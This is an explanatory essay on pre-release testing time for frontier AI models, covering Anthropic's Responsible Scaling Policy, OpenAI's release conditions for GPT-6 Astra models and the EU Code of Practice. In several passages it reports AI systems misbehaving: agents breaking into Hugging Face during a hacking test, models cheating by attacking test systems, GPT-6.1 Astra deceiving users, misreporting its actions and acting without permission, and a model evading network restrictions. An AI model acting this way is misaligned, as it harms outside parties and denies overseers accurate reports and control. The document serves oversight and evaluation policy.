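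Long tasks take time even when no human is involved. In one outside test, Mythos Preview tried to rediscover five key insights from an unpublished piece of machine-learning research. It found four, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had found two. It missed the fifth partly because each experiment took so long that it could run only a limited number. The card describes this test as "severely time constrained" and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. As models take on longer tasks, such tests may need longer windows, which would offset some of the time that automation saves elsewhere.

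Evaluators can also review a developer's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI chose this approach for gpt-oss, a model it released for anyone to download, because few outside groups had the equipment to repeat its experiments. OpenAI changed its method in response to the reviewers' comments. The process still took several weeks, and the reviewers depended on OpenAI for the evidence.

### Who keeps track of testing time

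Nobody is responsible for recording how long each evaluator had for testing. Most of the dates in the table are public because a developer or an evaluator chose to publish them, usually with the other's consent. After the launch, even testers who need OpenAI's written approval are free to publish what they find in the public version, but that testing is no longer pre-deployment evaluation.

METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check its report only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

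Outside scorecards collect some of the missing information. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed companies on whether they had commissioned external tests before release, who ran them and which risks they covered. Its later indicator added the longest continuous access any evaluator had received, given as a range. This makes companies easier to compare. The entries on external testing for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud read "Not Mentioned".

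The indicator has weaknesses. A company that gave one group three weeks and eight groups three days would get the same entry as one that gave all nine groups three weeks. Much of the information comes from the companies themselves, and there is no longest period listed for Anthropic. But the indicator does record whether external testing ended before a company's own staff began to use the model widely, which few system cards make clear. Testing ended before then at xAI but not at OpenAI, where the external results would have come too late to prevent any danger from that use.

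A newer arrangement may make each model's separate testing window less important. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters article of 15 October 2026, reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Evaluators already inside a company can prepare long before a model is finished, and can see for themselves when training ended and how much time was left for testing. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but says it can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. The day before the article, METR had proposed that developers allow timely publication and let evaluators be open about limits on their access.

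Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will also be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier, which currently includes SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, so they would need it even to complain publicly that they had too little time.

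## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: testing at fixed intervals

A developer can also promise to test its models at fixed intervals, whether or not a launch is planned. Unlike a launch date, which limits how long testers can work, a fixed interval limits how long the developer can go without testing. This matters because a model can become dangerous before anyone plans to release it, and a released model can gain abilities when people find better prompts and tools for it.

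Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for training and releasing more capable models, committed the company to testing at fixed intervals (Anthropic, 2023). The company lengthened the interval in October 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, and replaced it in February 2026 with a schedule for publishing reports.

### The two clocks in the 2023 policy

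The 2023 policy required Anthropic to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of training.

Effective compute counts better methods as extra computing power. If a new model performs as well as an old design would with four times the computing power, its effective compute has risen fourfold, even if part of the gain came from better training techniques. The three-month interval was for improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and better tools.

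Anthropic also built in a safety margin by aiming to design tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six, in effective compute, below the level of capability that worried it. If a model only just avoided the warning and was next tested after a fourfold increase in effective compute, it could still grow by another factor of 1.5 before using up the margin. This was meant to let training continue safely while evaluators worked.

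If a test gave a warning and the stronger safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training. The policy didn't require a pause when a test was late, although the staff member responsible for the policy had to report any shortcomings to the board every quarter.

### Three days late

*Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) reported the results of Anthropic's first review of its own compliance. Anthropic had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. The company said its teams used the extra days to improve elicitation, which made the evaluations better.

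The company's log of policy changes lists other shortcomings. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting a model to reason step by step or giving it several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic had also changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy, though one reading of an ambiguous rule required an update. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic concluded that none of this had posed more than minimal risk because its models were still far enough from the dangerous thresholds.

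Anthropic responded by extending the interval from three months to six, to avoid what it called "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It said the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods. The pressure to hurry came from a safety rule, whereas at OpenAI it came from a launch date.

The missing techniques are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Step-by-step prompting was standard by then, so poor planning could also explain why some tests lacked it. Anthropic's assurance about risk also depends partly on the tests whose elicitation it had described as incomplete.

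Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) also changed the testing procedure so that staff would "routinely" make a quick preliminary assessment of each model. They would then carry out a comprehensive assessment if the model had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect. The responsible officer could also order a full assessment at any time.

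In a comprehensive assessment, staff had to identify the likely ways a model could cause a catastrophe, test for the necessary skills, and try to elicit them as a realistic attacker would. They also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. If they could not show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold, Anthropic would treat it as having reached that threshold and strengthen its safeguards. The testing and the decision were "ideally" to be finished within about a month, but the policy set no consequence for taking longer.

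The revision may also have changed the deadline from one for finishing the tests to one for starting them. A commenter in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, read the revision this way and considered the change very reasonable, because a company can't easily promise a completion date if it doesn't know how long the tests will take. On this reading, however, up to about seven months could pass between completed rounds, compared with three months under the old rule.

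### How often effective compute rises fourfold

The October 2024 policy includes growth rates that can be used to estimate which testing deadline would come first. Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between about 2018 and May 2024. It estimated that better algorithms were equivalent to a further factor of 2.8 a year, and improvements after training to another factor of 3, though it called this last figure informal. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35 times a year.

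If effective compute grows steadily by a factor of *g* each year, a fourfold rise takes 12 × ln 4 ÷ ln *g* months.

| Growth counted | Factor per year | Time for a fourfold rise | First to run out with a 3-month limit | First to run out with a 6-month limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power only | 4.2 | 11.6 months | Calendar | Calendar |
| Computing power and algorithms | 11.8 | 6.7 months | Calendar | Calendar |
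| All three sources | 35 | 4.7 months | Calendar | Compute |

The last row applies to the 2023 definition of effective compute, which covered improvements in fine-tuning as well as in the main training. At that rate, effective compute would take 4.7 months to rise fourfold, so the three-month limit would always run out first. The compute trigger would come first only if effective compute grew more than 256-fold a year.

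The October 2024 policy measured effective compute from the model as it stood after its main training, and relied on the six-month limit to cover later improvements. The middle row therefore fits it best. In that row, the six-month limit still comes before the compute threshold, but only by about three weeks. If effective compute grew more than 16 times a year, the compute threshold would come first.

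These rates are industry averages for a period that ended in 2024. A single company's progress also comes in jumps. If a company trains a model with ten times the effective compute of its last one, the new model will pass the fourfold mark during training, no matter how recently the company last ran its tests. The compute trigger was most useful for such jumps.

On the same figures, with all three sources of growth, effective compute rises by a factor of about 2.4 in three months, 5.9 in six, and 8 after another month of testing. With the longer interval, if a model only just avoided a warning in one round, its successor could therefore use up the whole sixfold margin before the next round ended. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in the same revision, saying that nobody could yet predict with confidence how large it should be. The forecasts in the comprehensive assessment partly replaced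 it, but Anthropic described these as informal too.

### Version 3: dates for reports instead of tests

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaces the fourfold and six-month triggers with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In these reports, Anthropic describes its models' capabilities, the threats they pose and its safeguards, and explains whether it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports cover all its public models and any internal models it considers significantly riskier than those.

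When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those in its latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis, without waiting for the next report. For an internal model that could pose significant additional risks, it must do this within 30 days of determining that the model meets that description. Anthropic therefore controls when the deadline starts, and any time it spends deciding whether a borderline model qualifies does not count toward the 30 days.

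The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, policy and the behaviour of Anthropic's models. Anthropic (2026) calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress openly. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them: launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on its data retention policies.

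One of several reasons Anthropic gave for rewriting the policy was that tests had become less able to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most of the biological tests that staff could run quickly and easily, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Testing more often would not solve this problem, and a six-month interval may be too short for the studies that could.

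Anthropic also argued that a company pausing alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Version 3 therefore dropped the general commitment to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors.

The publication schedule has already become more flexible. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, a Risk Report only has to be complete up to a "coverage date" as much as 30 days before publication. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says staff can be more thorough if they don't have to add recent changes at short notice, which is much like the reason given in October 2024. A report published on 1 January with a coverage date of 2 December could therefore omit a safeguard weakened on 3 December. If the next report appears on 1 July, readers may not learn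 of the change for almost seven months.

Anthropic isn't necessarily testing less often now that the testing interval has ended. It launched new models in April, June, July and September 2026, and if it tests each one before release, it tests more often than a six-month rule would require. The old interval gave more protection in periods without launches, when a company might be using a powerful model internally or finding new ways to improve one it had already released.

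### Who checks the dates

The Responsible Scaling Officer is mainly responsible for carrying out the policy. Two of Anthropic's co-founders have held the post: Sam McCandlish, who was also chief technology officer, and, from October 2024, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. The officer approves decisions on developing and releasing models, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and receives reports of possible breaches. The chief executive and the officer jointly make the final decision on each Risk Report. Both therefore have a stake in the company's commercial success as well as in its compliance.

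Several other people can notice a missed deadline:

- Employees can report possible breaches, anonymously if they wish. Since version 3.0 they have been able to choose a recipient other than the officer, and a board member must be among the possible recipients if the complaint concerns the officer.
- The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. Anthropic must tell the board promptly about a confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk, but telling the public is optional.
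- At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and can object if the public version leaves out something important.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on changes to the policy, also receives the reports. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an external review.
- Roughly once a year, Anthropic is supposed to commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer looks at whether the company did what it promised, not at whether its judgements about risk were right.

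Unless the trust requests one, Anthropic has to obtain a full external review only if a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would need. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. The chief executive and the officer have approved the report by then, so the review can't delay their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report.

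In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that a round of tests had been three days late. It ran the tests privately, so outsiders were unlikely to discover the delay themselves. The disclosure showed that at least some breaches come to light, but readers had to rely on Anthropic's account of how many there were and how much they mattered. A missed Risk Report would be easier to spot. Anthropic published the first one in February 2026, so anyone could check whether a second had appeared by late August.

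Neither the 2024 policy nor version 3 sets a penalty for missing a deadline. Some American states have begun to require developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, though Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties.

### A correction or a weakening

Anthropic's management can propose a longer deadline, and its board can approve it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company doesn't need the agreement of anyone who relied on the old deadline. Under the 2024 policy, it had to publish a new version before the changes took effect, but it can now publish on the day they take effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight, for example by letting the trust demand a review, while others gave the company more discretion.

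There is a good case that the October 2024 extension was a sound correction. Anthropic had found that a short interval was producing worse tests, and a poor test can be more dangerous than a late one if it leads people to believe a model is safe. A company that could never revise an interval might meet it by running shallow tests. Anthropic also disclosed the lapse when it published the new rule, and said it was now tracking gaps in its elicitation.

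On the other reading, Anthropic missed a deadline by three days and then lengthened the interval by three months. A critic in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that "routinely" was too vague and that the company should have promised a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. That promise would have kept the benefit of the longer interval and set a firm limit. Version 3 then removed the interval, so readers who had accepted the longer one as a correction could no longer hold Anthropic to it.

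Opinions on version 3 are similarly divided. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. An Anthropic employee, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied in effect that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that people could easily get the impression that it was binding. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, were critical at first but became more positive. They preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow, and valued the new reports, especially on internal models. They also warned that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", and that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

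The October 2024 change is easier to defend as a correction than the change in version 3. In 2024 Anthropic identified a specific fault in its testing and made a change that could plausibly fix it, although it also gave up a firm schedule that it could have kept. The problems it described in 2026, ambiguous results and slow laboratory studies, are reasons to allow more time for particular tests, but they don't explain why the policy should set no maximum time between rounds of testing.

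Anthropic has set a useful standard for its Roadmap, which is to try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it failed to reach it. If the same standard applied to testing intervals, the company would have to show that the extra time had produced better tests. It could do this by publishing how long each round took, which elicitation techniques the staff used and which tests they left out. It could also require the trust's approval, not just its advice, before extending a deadline the company had already missed.

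## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: release that waits for conditions

A fixed interval makes a developer test on schedule, but it doesn't stop a release when the results are bad. In 2026 OpenAI held back two models because of test results. It delayed GPT-6 Astra, which had exceptional hacking skills, while it strengthened the safeguards. It then cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. Both releases depended on conditions in OpenAI's own policies rather than on a fixed interval.

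### From the first warning to release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was still tightening its security when the first worrying results for Astra arrived. On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability was Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

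Before it had a firm answer, OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also expanded its safety testing, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

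On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. Fortune (2026) noted that Astra was the first model at that level the company planned to release. OpenAI still declined to give a date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the rollout to selected customers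 began two days later. Only a small group of testers could at first use the most advanced hacking features, and OpenAI planned to extend that access later to people doing defensive security work.

The rollout began 27 days after the first announcement. Ignoring public holidays, a minimum period of 20 business days starting on 7 August would have ended on 4 September, one day after the rollout began. A release condition therefore doesn't always mean a longer wait than a fixed period.

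### How the condition worked

The first step is the threshold that OpenAI's framework calls Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI then tests whether the model has crossed the threshold. Astra scored 100% on a set of known software flaws, but it might have seen some of them in training, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule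 out" to a firm rating, and the stricter rules already applied during that time.

OpenAI can still release a model that crosses the threshold, but it must have stronger safeguards, both during development and before launch, against malicious users and against harmful actions the model might take on its own. When OpenAI then tested those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests in tests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

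OpenAI's leaders must then decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. They can release the model, release it with restrictions, send it back for more work or drop it. They chose to release Astra with restrictions, which let the company sell most of the product while limiting access to the riskiest part. This option makes it easier to respect a release condition, because the leaders don't have to choose between a full launch and none.

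The weakest step was deciding what counts as sufficient. OpenAI's standard was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. Without a stated minimum, it is hard to tell whether Astra met the condition or OpenAI fitted the condition to Astra's results, though a single pass mark might not make sense because refusals were only one layer, alongside software that detects misuse and monitors that can stop the model. OpenAI was also still running a new round of red-teaming when it announced that the safeguards were good enough.

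### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

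Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed the decision, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the Journal did not name them, as The Free Press Journal noted in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It is therefore unclear whether the bar was a fixed score or depended on how well the previous model had performed.

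The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI had kept to its launch date for GPT-4o, but this time it gave up the planned release.

A minimum testing period alone would not have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, because it runs out whatever the evaluators find.

### What a condition gains and what it risks

When a release must wait for evaluators to finish their work, the developer gains nothing by answering their questions slowly, because that delays its own launch. The developer also has a reason to fix faults quickly. In August, for example, OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first, while many other Astra projects stayed paused.

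However, the same commercial pressure gives the developer a reason to declare the condition met. OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose most of the tests and judged the results. In November, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to unwire.hk's summary of the report, *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), some employees feared that managers would put commercial interests first. Sources also said that some models bypassed safety measures to score higher in training, and gave plausible explanations that didn't reflect their actual reasoning. Such a model might also pass a release test without being safe.

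A developer can also change its conditions for release. In August, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover more of the training process, which would make the framework stricter. But in April 2025, the day before it released o3, the company had revised the framework to drop a testing requirement.

The opposite risk is that a model is withheld indefinitely. Defenders then can't use it to find and repair flaws, while the developer may go on using it internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not guarantee safety. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, before any release. A release condition doesn't prevent such harm unless similar conditions apply to training and internal use, as they did in part at OpenAI from August. Even then, a research model got around OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September, and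 the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

### When UK AISI's findings appeared

UK AISI tested Astra before its release but published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI had switched off OpenAI's software for blocking cyber misuse, so the results don't show how often this would happen in the public version.

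These findings complicate OpenAI's claim that Astra was its "most aligned model to date". Both sets of results can be right, because OpenAI and UK AISI tested different situations. OpenAI designed its trap around an incident it already knew about, and behaving well in that test doesn't guarantee that the model will behave well in other situations. A developer that chooses the tests for its own release condition can miss a problem this way without meaning to hide it.

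We can't tell from the publication date when OpenAI learned of the results. If UK AISI shared them before 3 September, OpenAI could have considered them, but the public could not, and the first customers had to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of how Astra behaved. Some delay in publication may be reasonable, since details of a successful attack can help criminals. UK AISI could still publish a general conclusion on launch day, and the date it gave the developer its results.

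### The holds announced in November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company was holding back models too. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had also moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

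Anthropic will extend the delay past the January date if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by then, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, while smaller research projects continue. The hold on releases lasts until Anthropic has better software for detecting misuse, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*. The hold evidently doesn't cover every new model, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

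Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research on making future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Work on safety and security is exempt. Unlike the hold on releases, this wait has a fixed minimum length. Amodei called it an experiment and wants Congress to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

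OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds, which would apply the idea of a release condition to the whole industry. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is one possible yardstick. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It said the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". A company that accepts such a disadvantage alone has a reason to relax its conditions, and a shared standard would reduce that pressure.

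### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could confirm some of the visible results of these decisions, but little of the reasoning behind them.

| Decision in 2026 | What outsiders could check | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some Astra work, 7 August | That Astra was not yet on sale | The test results, which work stopped, and the original release date |
| OpenAI rates Astra Critical, 1 September | The two new flaws, once the software's maintainers confirm them | Most test results, since ordinary users don't get the same access to hacking features |
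| OpenAI releases Astra with limits, from 3 September | Which requests the public version refuses | Whether the safeguards were sufficient |
| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra's October release, 28 September | Whether the model appeared in October | Which two evaluations it did worse on, its scores and the pass mark |
| Anthropic holds back new models, 30 November | Which models are on general release | Which models are waiting, and how good the misuse detection must be |
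| Anthropic delays pretraining, 30 November | An earlier statement to investors | The planned and actual start dates |

The statement to investors is better evidence than a blog post. In a 26 October filing, made before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". techtrenches.dev doubts that outsiders can audit the dates but accepts that some delay occurred, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

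Evaluators embedded in OpenAI could check more. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups. Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the evaluators establish it independently. thezvi argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they may not show whether a particular model met its conditions for release.

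## The European Code of Practice: adequate time for evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the release conditions for their own models and decided for themselves whether they had met those conditions. In the European Union, a regulator can check how a developer reached that judgement. The EU's AI Act requires companies to test the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes the time, access and help that evaluators should get. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time, not as a minimum.

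### How the Act and the Code fit together

The AI Act is binding law. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose advanced abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic computing operations. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed these duties would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

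Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it doesn't specify how long testing should take. The Code fills in such details. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, released the Code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* reports that by the end of that month Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to sign and Meta had refused.

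Under Article 55, companies can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised European standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Following such a standard gives a company a presumption of conformity, which means that a regulator assumes the company complies with the law unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Relying on the Code gives less protection, although techUK (2025), a British industry association, described the draft Code as providing the same presumption. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can therefore still find that a signatory tested a model inadequately.

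### What evaluators must receive

Appendix 3 of the safety chapter lists what a developer must give the teams that test its models:

- **Access** to the model, including, where appropriate, its reasoning, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information**, such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and past test results.
- **Time** to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results.
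- **Other resources**, including enough computing power for long and repeated runs, enough staff, and engineers who can find software bugs or refusals that lower the scores.

The appendix also sets a standard for elicitation, which indirectly requires time. Evaluators must at least match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and must test it with the kinds of tools it will have in normal use. If a developer is worried about a skilled group that could spend months on an attack, a few days of testing with outdated prompts is unlikely to meet the standard, regardless of how many days the Code mentions.

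The appendix requires developers to give independent external evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, on the same basis as internal teams. An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and can reach its own conclusions. The developer can't store or analyse the test questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission, which helps keep the tests out of future training data.

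External evaluators must have expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience with model evaluations and adequate information security. They don't have to be based in the EU. Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch. This therefore did not in itself breach the Code, provided that qualified American evaluators tested the model.

### Whether 20 business days is a rule

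Appendix 3 requires that evaluators have time "as appropriate" for the risk, the testing method and the novelty of that method. It gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and methods. A developer could reasonably allow less time for an automated test it has run many times. It might have to allow more for a new kind of human uplift study, so 20 days may not be enough to comply.

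Because the example applies to "most" cases, a developer that allows five days for ordinary tests of a dangerous capability would still have to explain why its case is unusual. METR's ten days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would also need an explanation but would not automatically be a breach.

The Code doesn't specify when the 20 days begin. The period covers designing and debugging the tests as well as running them, so a developer could count eight days of preparation and give the evaluators only 12 with the model it plans to release. An evaluator might object that nobody can properly adapt a test to a model without using it. The Code also has no rule about restarting the 20 days if the developer replaces the model partway through, as OpenAI did during METR's work.

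The Code doesn't say what happens if testing is unfinished after 20 days either, but it does set a condition for release. Before putting a model on the market, a developer must complete a full risk assessment and determine that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors. One such error is that evaluators may have failed to bring out the model's full ability. A developer that cuts testing short should therefore assume a larger error and be more cautious about releasing the model. But the developer decides how large the margin should be.

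The 20-day example came late in the drafting. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the first draft to 14 November 2024, the second to 19 December and the third to 11 March 2025. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) promised evaluators "enough time" but gave no number of days. The final text of July 2025 included the example.

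The second draft did include numerical targets for other things. One suggested that the engineering hours a company spends on elicitation when testing for the highest risks should average 75% of the hours spent on its largest project outside safety. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, objected that companies would have to nearly double their engineering staff or sharply cut their other work. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all such targets and told readers not to expect them in the final version.

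A target for hours could have become a quota, with companies recording hours instead of improving their tests. An example is less likely to have this effect because meeting it proves little, but it is harder to enforce, since a developer can argue that its case isn't typical.

### When a developer can do without outside evaluators

The second draft required outside testing only if a developer couldn't show that its model posed no more risk than those already on the European market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the third draft had considerably weakened the Code's safeguards overall, but welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. During the last round of drafting, the European think tank interface proposed making outside assessment the default,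 with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody qualified.

The final Code comes close to that proposal. Developers must use external evaluators for each systemic risk unless one of two exceptions applies.

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must have been on the market before the Code's publication, or have gone through the full assessment, with its report delivered to the AI Office. The developer must also know the earlier model well, which the Code assumes if it built the model itself. It then has to establish three things about the new model:

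- It doesn't expect the new model to create a materially different way of causing the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no other difference, for example in design or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

A developer makes this comparison separately for each risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify for all of them. A new flagship model that is much better at programming than its predecessor will rarely qualify for the hacking risk, though it could still qualify for another. If the developer later finds that the older model wasn't safe enough to serve as a reference, it has six months to find another reference model or carry out the steps it skipped.

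A weakness of the Code is that a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. Some of those models had very short testing periods. The developer must have no reasonable grounds to think the older model's risks are unacceptable, but it may meet that condition only because it barely looked for problems.

The second exception applies if a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must start searching early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. These 20 days are separate from the 20 business days for testing. If the search fails, the developer can rely on its internal tests, but it must consider the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

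### The dates around one launch

Besides giving evaluators adequate time, developers have to meet several deadlines before a release. They come in this order:

1. **Notification.** The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criteria for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so they often know this before training ends.
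2. **Framework.** The developer must approve a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses risks, which risks it accepts and who is responsible. This is due within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before the launch, whichever comes first. The AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days of the approval.
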